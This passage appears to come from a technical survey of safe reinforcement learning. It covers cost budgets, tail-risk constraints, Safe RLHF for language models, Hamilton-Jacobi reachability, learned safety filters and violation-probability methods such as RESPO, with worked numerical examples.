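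Late harm nearly disappears if costs are discounted. Suppose a policy always crashes at step 500 and the crash costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected discounted cost is

$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066,$$

which is within a budget of 0.01, even though the violation probability is 1. Any certain crash from step 459 onwards would pass. The discount also rewards delay, since moving a crash from step 100 to step 500 cuts its cost by 98% without preventing it.

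Discounting matters because people sometimes read the budget as a probability. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) assign a cost of 1 to a violation and then end the episode. They describe the resulting cost as "the failure probability discounted over time" and say that this makes the threshold more intuitive to choose. This reading is reasonable for a 20-step episode, because even a failure at the last step counts as 0.82. With 500-step episodes, a designer who sets the budget to 0.01, expecting at most one failure in a hundred episodes, could get a failure near the end of every episode.

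A smaller budget is a clumsy fix. To rule out a guaranteed crash at any point in the first 1,000 steps, the budget would have to be below 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, which would also limit the chance of a crash at the start to 0.004%. It works better to limit the future cost from every state the agent visits, as Zhang and colleagues do. Twenty steps before the crash, its discounted cost is 0.82, far above their limit of 0.1. Designers can also leave costs undiscounted, but they should check that training uses undiscounted costs too. In the implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the value functions were trained on discounted targets, while the evaluation used undiscounted totals.

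### Harms that do add up

Expected cost is still a reasonable measure of wear, energy use or exposure. Suppose 1,000 robots with a shared maintenance budget each run one episode of the policy that has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth, and the cost is battery wear. If the runs are independent, total wear averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 950, so the fleet is almost certain to stay within a shared budget of 25,000. The fleet owner pays for the total, so it doesn't matter which robots wore out their batteries.

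Expected cost is also the easiest constraint to work with. If rewards and costs share a discount factor, a designer can subtract the cost from the reward at a fixed weight and train an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on the result. Wachi and colleagues point to several algorithms with proofs of optimality or safety. Open-source toolkits such as OmniSafe, SafePO and FSRL include CPO.

### Limiting the worst episodes

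A designer who is worried about bad episodes can cap the average cost of the worst ones instead of the average of all of them. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which finance also uses. CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and a standard formula for it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-z,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

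where C is the total cost of an episode. The best z is the cost at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average excess over it. For policy A, one episode in a hundred costs 100 and the rest cost nothing. The worst ten out of a hundred therefore include one of 100 and nine of 0, and their average is 10.

| Policy | Average cost | Worst 10% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
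| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to 5 rules out A and leaves B as the best choice, whereas a budget of 5 on the average cost of all episodes would have accepted A. But B still enters the soft ground in half of its episodes, so a tail constraint can't replace a limit on the violation probability. The choice of α also matters, because the accident that costs 1,000 once in 10,000 episodes adds only 1 to the average of the worst tenth.

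*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) explains the advantage of limiting CVaR over a simpler limit on value at risk, the cost that only a chosen fraction of episodes exceed. Value at risk doesn't measure how bad those episodes are. If A's rare episodes cost 10,000 instead of 100, its value at risk at the 10% level would still be zero, but its CVaR would rise from 10 to 1,000.

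In one Lagrangian method that Tetteh and Fleming tested, a network predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost of each action instead of a single expected value. The policy update penalises the average of the highest quantiles, and the multiplier follows the average cost of the worst recent episodes. On navigation tasks with many hazards, reward collapsed under this and other stricter constraints before the tail of the cost distribution came within budget. On two running tasks with a speed limit, training an ordinary Lagrangian method with a budget below the real one was enough to bring the tail within budget. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference to whether the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded.

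Tail constraints make the estimation problem worse, because most episodes contribute nothing to the estimate. The worst 2% of a batch of 100 is two episodes. Tangri and Calliess therefore use the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost, which every episode helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality turns these into an upper bound on the chance that an episode's cost exceeds a limit ℓ above the mean:

$$\Pr(C>\ell)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

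The method requires its upper bound on the probability of exceeding the limit to be at most the tolerated probability. The bound holds for any distribution with a finite variance, so it is often far too high. Policy A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, so for a limit of 5 unsafe steps the bound is 99 / (99 + 16), or 86%, while the true probability is 1%. With a tolerance of 2%, the method would reject A even though A complies, and would accept B, whose bound is about 1.2%.

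In one of their tests, a four-legged robot has to run fast on a limited battery, and at most 2% of episodes may exceed the energy limit. Their method, Canary, exceeded the limit in 0.2% of episodes and stayed within the 2% tolerance in all 30 training runs, but it earned less than half as much reward as CPO. CPO, which they trained on a yes-or-no signal for exceeding the limit, did so in 3% of episodes on average and never met the tolerance. They also checked the common simplifying assumption that the total cost follows a bell curve. For the battery task, that assumption would have underestimated how often the robot exceeded the limit by a factor of about two million.

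### Cost budgets for language models

Developers have applied the same method to chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. A single preference score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), people judged the two qualities separately, and developers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The language model then learned to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a threshold.

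Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier, as in the robot example. Each answer is an episode, and each word or word fragment in it is an action. The reward and cost come only at the end of the answer. The multiplier depends on a moving average of recent costs, so one very harmful answer among thousands of harmless ones barely changes it.

The costs also differ from those in robotics because they can be negative. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how training pushes the cost of answers that people labelled unsafe above zero and the cost of safe answers below it. A very safe answer can therefore offset an unsafe one in the total, whereas a safe robot episode adds nothing to it.

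Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although the second answer is unsafe. If safe answers counted as zero, the average would be 2.5 and the model would exceed the limit. The effect also appeared in training. Their initial model already had an average cost below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

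They fix this by replacing negative costs with zero before averaging. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so requiring a zero average amounts to banning unsafe answers. With this change, the number of unsafe answers fell. However, the ban depends on the cost model, so a harmful answer that the model scores below zero still passes.

More recent work has changed other parts of the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its constraint, and adds a statistical one. Because Safe RLHF constrains expected harmfulness, a model can meet the constraint with high confidence and still give a harmful answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via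 Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. It also describes a 2026 method called RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, so a few very safe answers should no longer offset a harmful one.

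## Training with an unsafe set when outcomes are certain

Under a cost budget, an agent will take unsafe steps whenever the reward is high enough. Training it to stay out of an unsafe set altogether requires a different quantity, the closest the agent will come to the set even if it avoids it as well as possible from now on. The simplest case is a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. A fixed policy then either enters the unsafe set from a given start or never does, so its violation probability is 0 or 1.

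### The reachability value and the feasible set

For a policy π that starts in state s, the number that matters is the lowest safety margin h along the whole trajectory, which is negative if the policy ever enters the unsafe set. The reachability value V is the best that any policy can do:

$$V^\pi(s)=\min_{t\ge 0}\,h(s_t),\qquad V(s)=\max_\pi V^\pi(s).$$

The feasible set contains every state with V(s) ≥ 0, because from there at least one policy never enters the unsafe set. Control theorists study this value as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes as one of the most widely used approaches to hard safety constraints in reinforcement learning. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) also cover unsafe sets that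 move, such as a forklift, for a finite horizon.

Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. At 8 metres from the wall, its margin is +8 metres, so it is outside the unsafe set. But it is also outside the feasible set, because even under full braking its margin would fall to 8 − 10 = −2 metres, counting distance past the face of the wall as negative. At a distance of d metres and a speed of v m/s, the value (the lowest margin under full braking) is d − v²/10, so the fastest feasible speed at 8 metres is about 8.9 m/s.

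The value is also lower for crashes at higher speed. From 8 metres the value is −2, because the braking vehicle needs 2 more metres to stop, and it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. From 5 metres the value is −5, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 7.1 m/s.

A cost estimate also predicts this crash well before the impact. If a crash has a cost of 1, the time step is a tenth of a second and the discount factor is 0.99, the expected cost from 8 metres is about 0.89, because the vehicle reaches the wall within 12 steps. An agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier of 2 on this cost will still drive into this state if doing so brings more than about 1.8 in extra reward, whereas the reachability value excludes the state whatever the reward.

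A designer can get the same exclusion with costs by requiring the expected cost to be zero from every feasible starting state. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove that the expected cost from a state is zero exactly when the policy stays safe from that state onward. The objection in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that expected costs average the danger over a whole trajectory therefore applies to cost budgets above zero.

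### Working backwards one step at a time

The lowest margin on a trajectory is either the current margin or the lowest margin from the next state onwards, whichever is smaller. The agent can't change the current margin, only which state s′ comes next. This gives a rule, or "backup", for computing V from its own values one step later:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{a}V(s')\Big\}.$$

With one-second steps and full braking, the vehicle goes from 8 metres at 10 m/s to 0.5 metres at 5 m/s, and then comes to rest at −2 metres. The backup starts at the final state, which has a value of −2, and moves back one step per update. The state before it gets min{0.5, −2} = −2, and the first state gets min{8, −2} = −2.

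Classical methods apply this rule to every point on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a grid over distance and speed has 10,000 points, but a grid for a robot with six state dimensions has a trillion. Reinforcement learning replaces the grid with a neural network trained on sampled transitions, using the network's current estimate of V(s′) as part of the target. That estimate starts out wrong, and the backup doesn't always correct it.

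The backup is not a contraction, so its equation can have more than one solution. For example, a car parked 8 metres from the wall can stay where it is, so s′ may be the same state, and the rule becomes V = min{8, V}. The correct value is 8, but −2 and every other number up to 8 also satisfy the equation. If the network's initial value is −2 and its estimate for moving off is no higher, further updates will never correct the error.

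Fisac and colleagues' 2019 remedy, which most later methods use, mixes in the current margin:

$$V_\gamma(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{a}V_\gamma(s')\Big\}.$$

For the parked car, V = 8 is now the equation's only solution, and each update multiplies the error by at most γ. For the same reason, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted backup for road vehicles.

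The discount also moves the boundary of the feasible set. For the moving vehicle, the discounted value is a weighted average of the margins on the way to the wall, and the large early margins raise it. The table below gives the distance from the wall at which the vehicle, moving at 10 m/s, appears able to stop in time, using time steps of 0.1 s.

| Discount factor γ | Apparent stopping distance | Updates that guarantee a 99% smaller error |
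|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.2 m | 44 |
| 0.95 | 7.1 m | 90 |
| 0.99 | 9.3 m | 459 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 m | 4,603 |
| 1 (no discount) | 10 m | no guarantee |

At γ = 0.95, the vehicle at 8 metres has a value of +0.9, so it looks safe even though it is certain to crash. The error is always in this direction because the discounted target is never lower than the undiscounted one. The learned safe set can therefore contain states where failure is certain, even if the network fits its targets perfectly. A shorter time step makes the problem worse unless γ is also higher. With γ = 0.9, the apparent stopping distance is 8.8 metres with one-second steps but only 5.2 metres with 0.1-second steps.

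*λ-Reachability* describes the trade-off in the table as a coupling between training stability and accuracy. The usual compromise is to start with a low discount factor and raise it during training. The paper's baseline raises it from 0.9 to 0.99.

### Reward inside the feasible set, safety outside it

An agent that only maximises V is as safe as possible and not much use. It stays as far from the wall as it can, even when it has plenty of room. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2022, points out that the safest action is necessary only at the edge of the feasible set. Further inside, the agent can pursue its task. Some earlier methods trained a safe policy and a task policy separately and switched between them. The 2022 method trains a single policy with two objectives, depending on where the episode starts. In the sign convention used here, the problem is

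$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[R^\pi(s_0)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_0\in F\}+V^\pi(s_0)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_0\notin F\}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi(s_0)\ge 0\ \text{ for all possible } s_0\in F,$$

where F is the feasible set and R^π is the expected total reward. From a start inside F, the agent must stay safe for good and earns as much as it can. From a start outside F, a violation is inevitable, so reward stops counting and the agent makes its worst violation as small as possible. The vehicle that starts at 8 metres should brake as hard as it can.

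Nobody knows F at the start of training. The method gets round this with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, which a neural network supplies. It trains the policy to maximise the average of

$$R^\pi(s)+\lambda(s)\,V^\pi(s),$$

while each multiplier rises for as long as V^π(s) is negative. In a feasible state, the policy eventually becomes safe and the multiplier settles. In an infeasible state no policy can make V^π(s) reach zero, so the multiplier climbs to a cap that the designer sets high enough to drown out the reward. The multipliers therefore sort the states during training, which the single multiplier of an expected-cost budget cannot do.

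The paper proves convergence to a locally optimal policy, but only for finite MDPs and under other conditions that its neural-network experiments do not strictly meet. The experiments still support the basic idea. In the first, which used a point with a position and a velocity, the learned feasible set closely matched the true set computed by a grid method.

In the second, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitudes of 0.5 to 1.5. The reachability-trained policy tracked the part of the circle it could reach and ended training with no violations. Its learned feasible set excluded states at the altitude limit where the quadrotor was already moving outwards, much like the state of the vehicle 8 metres from the wall. A policy with an ordinary Lagrangian cost constraint earned more reward but broke the altitude limits. A third policy, based on a hand-designed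 safety function (a control barrier function), also committed no violations but mostly flew horizontally because the function ruled out too many states.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also reports the fewest violations among the methods it compared on Safety Gym navigation tasks, with up to 112 sensor readings as input. Its safety claim covers only the finished policy. The method explores the edge of the feasible set, so it caused more violations early in training and is a poor choice for learning on a real vehicle. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) adds that training the policy together with the reward and safety values can be unstable.

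### When only the worst moment counts

The 2022 method has three weaknesses outside the feasible set, even when outcomes are certain. A field robot that starts 1 metre inside a patch of soft ground can show all three.

| Behaviour | Margins (metres) | Unsafe steps out of 100 | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight out | −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8, … | 2 | −1.0 |
| Stays in the patch | −1.0, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9, … | 100 | −1.0 |

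Both behaviours have the same reachability value from the start, since neither can undo the first step. Ganai and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, call this a weak training signal because, if the agent improves part of its trajectory without changing the worst violation, the value stays the same for every state before that violation. A robot that learned to leave after 50 steps instead of 100 would see no change in its value from the start.

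They also note that the agent can accumulate any number of violations smaller than the worst one. Once the robot has been 1 metre deep, spending time at 0.9 metres doesn't change its lowest margin. From −0.9 metres, staying put is as good as leaving, because the lowest margin is −0.9 either way. The robot may therefore never return to the feasible set, even though it could do so in two steps.

Choosing actions by the value of the next state alone would break the tie in this example, since −0.4 is better than −0.9. It would not help a robot that has yet to reach the deepest point on its path. If the only way out crosses a spot 2 metres deep, every route to that spot has a value of −2, however many steps it takes.

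This hardly affects the braking vehicle, because its run ends with the crash, but it matters a lot for a robot that could recover. A summed cost does distinguish the two behaviours in the table, and Ganai, Gong and colleagues use one outside the feasible set in their method, RESPO.

### Backups that keep the boundary in place

Several papers from 2026 tackle the distortion that discounting causes. The neatest fix multiplies each later margin by a power of γ before taking the minimum, instead of mixing in the current margin. The backup becomes

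$$V(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\ \gamma\max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so a violation's value stays negative however late the violation comes. With γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, the vehicle at 8 metres has a value of about −0.75, where the usual discounted backup gave +0.9. The update is also a contraction. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, develop the theory of this approach in continuous time. They prove that the backup has a single solution, equal to the discounted value from control theory. In their numerical tests, the computed boundaries agreed with those of a standard solver. They write the theory for reaching a target and state that avoiding a set works the same way.

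Discounting preserves the sign of the value but, on an infinite horizon, not its size. A positive margin far in the future shrinks towards zero, so every permanently safe state has a value of exactly zero, whether the agent passes the hazard at 1 centimetre or 10 metres. Late violations also have values close to zero. With γ = 0.99, a violation 2 metres deep at step 500 has a value of about −0.013, and a neural network could easily get its sign wrong. The boundary may therefore be hard to learn even though it is exact in theory.

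A finite horizon removes the need for a discount. V equals h at the last step, and each earlier step depends only on a later one that the agent has already solved, so the parked car's circular equation never arises. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) makes this argument but keeps a discount as an option because discounting can give a denser training signal.

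In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) also work backwards from a final time, with separate network weights for each time slice. Within a slice, their training target mixes the known value at the next time with the unknown value at a nearby state in the current slice. The unknown value has a weight below 1, which makes the update a contraction without discounting. If the time step and the spatial step are equal, the weight is one half, and each pass halves the error. They prove that the result approaches the true value as both steps shrink. To guard against false confidence, they simulate the learned controller from each training state and keep the lower of the two estimates. The method needs a model of how the system moves, which many reinforcement-learning agents lack.

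The method was tested on simulated systems with up to 40 state dimensions. It was only competitive with earlier methods on the usual measure, the share of states labeled correctly, but it placed the boundary more accurately in the two systems where this was checked. A braking vehicle needs an accurate boundary, and a method can misplace it while still labeling most states correctly.

*λ-Reachability* keeps an infinite horizon but looks further ahead in each update. The update follows a recorded trajectory for a random number of steps, about 100 on average at the main setting, and takes the worst safety reading along the way. It includes the network's estimate for the final state only with some probability, which falls as the number of steps grows. One parameter sets how far the update looks ahead and another keeps it a contraction, so a designer can improve accuracy without losing stability.

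Its tests used a Unitree G1 humanoid, in simulation and on hardware, with balance and collision constraints. The learned values identified unsafe states and estimated margins better than values learned with the usual one-step discounted update. However, they measure how safe one given walking policy is, not how safe the best possible policy would be. The test labels are also based on the assumption that a robot still upright at the end of its recording would have stayed upright.

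### Policies with more than one safe action

Choosing an action can be hard even when the feasible set is known. A quadrotor that flies straight at a pole can pass it on the left or on the right. Many policies pick actions from a bell curve, which has a single peak. If the network learns from both routes, the peak may end up between them, at an action that steers the quadrotor into the pole.

*Safe Score Matching* uses a diffusion policy to avoid this. Such a policy starts with a random action and removes the noise in small steps, as image generators do, and it can represent several separate groups of good actions. In a feasible state, training pushes actions towards higher reward and allows only those that the safety network predicts are safe. In an infeasible state, it pushes them towards a smaller worst violation. In one test, starting from nearly the same position each time, the trained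 agent passed the obstacles on the left in some runs and on the right in others.

On two quadrotor tasks and a simulated F-16, the method had the best or nearly the best task performance and rarely labelled an unsafe state as safe. It also had the lowest cost on two Safety Gymnasium speed-limit tasks. Outside the feasible set, it still trains the policy to minimize the worst violation, which according to the paper does not guarantee recovery. Its safety network uses the discounted backup from 2019, so the learned boundary can also include unsafe states.

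### Learned safety filters for robots

A designer can also leave the task policy unchanged and put a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter needs a network Q(s, a) that estimates the lowest margin if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter allows the action if Q is above a small threshold and otherwise substitutes a safer one.

Suppose the vehicle's task policy would hold its speed at 10 m/s, and the filter allows a step only if it leads to a value of at least 0.5 metres. At 12 metres from the wall, another step of 0.1 seconds would take the vehicle to 11 metres, where the value is 1, so the filter allows it. At 11 metres, the next step would reduce the value to 0, so the filter brakes and the vehicle stops 1 metre from the wall. The threshold is meant to allow for learning errors, but it may be too small to offset the effect of discounting.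 With γ = 0.99, the filter would also let the vehicle continue from 10.9 to 9.9 metres, where the discounted value is about 0.6, still above the threshold, but the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

Filters are attractive for robots because one filter can guard many task policies. *CrossSafe* trains one filter for several robots. The same hand movement may be safe for one two-armed robot but drive another's elbow into a shelf, so the filter takes the position and speed of every link as input. It outputs a change in each joint angle, which controls the whole arm and not just the hand. In simulation, the filter was trained on four robots and tested on a fifth, and this was repeated until each of the five had been left out of training once. The filter reduced collisions on the unfamiliar robot, and training on four robots worked better than training on one.

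The unsafe set usually stays fixed, so a new safety rule requires a new filter. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a filter that takes the rule as a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid certain objects. The robot's task policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A separate filter is useful because adding a safety rule to that instruction can have little effect on what the robot does. When the filter rejects a proposed action, it samples alternatives, some from its own safe policy and some close to the original action, and picks the safe one that changes the action least.

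The filter reduced violations in simulated pick-and-place, wiping and stacking tasks. Some of the reduction carried over to rules not used in training, though these came from the same families as the training rules.

A rule stated in words doesn't define a safety margin, so the states that violate it have to be identified some other way. For simple geometric rules, the designer can write the margin by hand. For spills or toppled objects, Tabbara and colleagues consider asking a vision-language model whether an image shows a violation, and they tested eleven such models on scenes from 5,000 robot trajectories. The yes-or-no answer becomes one of two constants, so the margin doesn't show how close a state is to a violation. If those constants are +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe, and the network uses the usual discounted backup with γ = 0.99, a state from which failure is certain in 69 steps still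 has a positive value, which doesn't trigger the filter until failure is closer.

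## Training with an unsafe set when outcomes are random

When an action can lead to several next states, the backup for the lowest margin has to average over them. The average can come before or after the minimum, but neither order gives the probability of a violation.

Suppose a drone hovers 1 metre outside a no-fly zone. In the next second, a gust will carry it either well clear, to a state with a value of 5, or 1 metre into the zone, to a state with a value of −1. The odds are even. Averaging before taking the minimum gives

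$$\min\{1,\ 0.5\times 5+0.5\times(-1)\}=\min\{1,\,2\}=1,$$

which is the value the drone would have if it could hover safely at 1 metre for good. Averaging after the minimum gives

$$0.5\times\min\{1,5\}+0.5\times\min\{1,-1\}=0.$$

That is lower, but a state with a value of zero still counts as feasible. The true violation probability is 0.5.

The expected lowest margin here is correctly zero, but the same average can come from a very different risk of violation. It would also be zero if the gust carried the drone 9 metres into the zone with probability 0.1 and left it 1 metre outside otherwise.

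Averaging after the minimum also gives the wrong value when the gust is more than one step away. Suppose the drone flies from 1 metre to 3 metres outside the zone before the gust comes. The value at 3 metres is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1, so the value at the start is min{1, 1} = 1. The correct expected lowest margin is still 0, and half of the runs still end in the zone. Training a network on sampled transitions produces this error, because it takes the smaller of the current margin and the value of one sampled next state, then averages over the samples.

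A designer could use the worst possible next value instead of an average. That gives −1 for the drone, but it would also give −1 if the odds of the bad gust were one in a million.

### A recursion for the violation probability

The violation probability has its own backup, which does handle random outcomes. Let φ(s) be the probability that a run from state s ever enters the unsafe set U under a given policy. If s is in U, the run has already violated the specification, so φ(s) = 1. Otherwise, the run violates it only if the rest of the run does, and the probability of that is the average over the next states:

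$$\varphi(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in U,\\ \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(s')\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the drone stays clear after a good gust, the next values are 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, which is correct. Starting one step earlier doesn't change the answer.

Ganai and colleagues write the same rule as the maximum of the average next value and an indicator that is 1 in U and 0 elsewhere. Their proof shows why averaging before or after taking the maximum now gives the same result. If the indicator is 1, the maximum is 1 whatever comes next, and if it is 0, the maximum is the next value. A margin can take any value, so the minimum may be the margin in some outcomes and the next value in others, and the order can then matter.

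With a finite horizon, the designer can work backwards from the last step. If the drone has a 0.1% chance of entering the zone at every step and n steps remain, the rule gives φₙ = 0.001 + 0.999φₙ₋₁, so φₙ = 1 − 0.999ⁿ. To find the safest policy, the agent picks the action with the lowest average next value at each step.

The parked-car problem from the previous section recurs when the horizon is infinite. If the car never moves, the rule reduces to φ = φ, which any number between 0 and 1 satisfies. Learning methods therefore usually add a discount factor here too.

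### When no policy is free of risk

With noise, there may be no state from which a policy can avoid the unsafe set with certainty. Suppose that at each step, wherever the drone is, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a gust carries it into the zone. Even the safest policy then has a violation probability of about 0.1% over 1,000 steps. That is well within a 1% limit, but the zero-risk feasible set is empty. Under the objective of reachability constrained learning, reward counts only inside that set, so the drone would stay as far from the zone as possible and never make a delivery.

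The designer can avoid this by tolerating some risk, but over a long horizon the violation probability may no longer distinguish between policies. For example, a policy with a 0.1% chance of a violation at every step and one with a 1% chance are both almost certain to have a violation if the horizon is long enough.

| Horizon | 0.1% per step | 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.10 | 0.63 |
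| 1,000 steps | 0.63 | 0.99996 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 |

Over an infinite horizon, both policies are certain to violate the specification eventually, so the violation probability is the same for both, even though the first policy lasts 1,000 steps on average before a violation and the second lasts 100. For a machine that runs indefinitely, a limit on the chance of a violation per shift or per flight is more useful than a limit on the chance of ever having one.

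Only the first violation counts, so two policies under which the warehouse robot slips into the forklift lane in 1% of runs score the same, even if the robot drives out after 2 steps under one and after 98 under the other. Once the robot is in the lane, φ is 1 whatever it does next, so an agent that minimises φ alone has no reason to leave.

### Weighing reward by the chance of a violation

Ganai and colleagues designed RESPO in 2023 to deal with both the empty feasible set and the lack of interest in recovery. Instead of sorting states into feasible and infeasible, it trains a network to estimate p(s), the violation probability from state s under the safest policy. The agent then maximises the average over states of

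$$\big(1-p(s)\big)\big(R^\pi(s)-\lambda\,C^\pi(s)\big)-p(s)\,C^\pi(s),$$

where R^π and C^π are the expected discounted totals of reward and violation cost, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier.

If p(s) is 0, the agent maximises reward with a penalty on violations. If p(s) is 1, it only limits the total harm, which gives the robot in the lane a reason to drive out. For values between 0 and 1, dividing the formula by 1 − p shows that each unit of cost offsets λ + p/(1 − p) units of reward. With λ = 10, that is about 10 units of reward at p = 0.1, 19 at p = 0.9 and 109 at p = 0.99.

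The formal problem also requires the expected cost to be zero, with probability 1 − p(s). In a noisy environment, some cost may always remain. Costs are never negative and the update subtracts no budget, so the multiplier can only rise. It stops rising when it reaches a cap set by the designer or when its learning rate has shrunk to zero.

Nobody knows the safest policy in advance, so RESPO relies on its components learning at different speeds. The networks for reward and cost learn fastest, followed by the policy, the violation estimate and finally the multiplier. Because the policy changes faster than the estimate, it can become safe before the estimate settles. If the estimate learns too fast, it describes the current policy, which may be far from the safest one. If it learns too slowly, the multiplier gets very large. When Ganai and colleagues made the estimate's learning rate ten times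 higher or lower, reward fell by about half. When they changed the rate by another factor of ten in either direction, reward fell close to zero.

They prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, but only for finite MDPs and under assumptions about these learning speeds. They also prove, for deterministic environments only, that an agent outside the feasible set will return to it if some policy can bring it back and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

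As with discounted costs, the estimate is too low for distant violations. Outside the unsafe set, the training target for p(s) is γ times the estimate for the next state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the general setting in their experiments, a crash that is certain to happen in 100 steps has an estimate of

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

The agent therefore gives reward a weight of 0.63 in a state where a crash is inevitable.

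The same discount does allow policies to be ranked when runs never end. For a constant risk q per step, the discounted estimate from a safe state is γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)), which is 0.09 for the policy with a 0.1% risk and 0.50 for the policy with a 1% risk. Each estimate is the probability of a violation during a run of random length, averaging about 100 steps, rather than the probability of ever having one.

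### How RESPO performed

Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on two tasks from each of three sets of simulated environments (Safety Gym, PyBullet and MuJoCo), training each method five times per task. In PointButton, a Safety Gym task, the agent must press a series of buttons while avoiding moving objects, fixed hazards and the wrong buttons. Reachability constrained learning earned slightly more reward there than RESPO but had over three times the violations. In HalfCheetah, where a running robot must not go too far backwards, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the safety methods.

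In DroneCircle, a quadrotor earns reward for flying around a circle and must stay between two boundaries. An ordinary Lagrangian method with a cost budget earned more reward there than RESPO, but its cost settled near the budget, while RESPO's was almost zero.

A Lagrangian method with a budget of zero had few violations, but its reward also fell close to zero because the multiplier grew too quickly and the penalty outweighed the reward. When RESPO's violation estimate was added to reachability constrained learning, the agent earned a fair amount of reward but had very high costs. Estimating where violations are likely was therefore not enough, and the agent also needed a summed cost to make it leave the unsafe set.

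The method is meant for random environments, but DroneCircle is the only one of these tasks for which the paper describes adding noise to the transitions, at 5% per step. In the other tasks, much of the randomness may come from how the policy chooses actions. The comparisons also use total cost, so they are better evidence that the method reduces overall harm than that it reduces the number of episodes with a violation.

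RESPO can also rank several unsafe sets by importance, using a separate violation estimate for each. In one test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel. Avoiding the walls came first, keeping more than 0.5 metres apart came second, and staying within 0.8 metres of each other for communication came last. The RESPO drones never touched the walls, but they briefly broke both distance rules so that one could wait while the other went through. Drones trained with the other methods, which had no such ranking, hit the walls.

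### Reaching a goal with a required probability

A robot can keep its violation probability at zero by never leaving its charging station, but then it makes no deliveries. A reach-avoid specification therefore requires the agent to reach a target without entering the unsafe set on the way. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse vehicle that must get to a loading dock without hitting a worker. The vehicle must succeed with at least a chosen probability p while using as little battery as possible.

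A run can fail either by entering the unsafe set before reaching the goal or by never reaching the goal. If the success probability is at least 0.95, the probability of entering the unsafe set before reaching the goal is therefore at most 0.05. But a success rate of 80% does not mean that 20% of runs were unsafe, because some of the failed runs may have stayed safe without reaching the goal.

Their problem divides the states by a threshold p on the probability of success, whereas RESPO uses a gradual weighting. In states where some policy can succeed with probability p or more, the agent must do so at the lowest expected cost. In all other states, it only maximises its chance of success.

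The exact success probability is usually too hard to compute, so Pan and colleagues look for a reach-avoid probability certificate, a function that never exceeds it. An earlier condition by Bai Xue, a coauthor of the paper, provides one by giving the target a value of 1, the unsafe set a value of 0 and every other state γ times the average next value. A run that succeeds after N steps contributes γ to the power N and a failed run contributes 0, so the result is never above the true probability. However, the network learns nothing until the vehicle first reaches the dock, and an agent also trying to save energy may stay near the start.

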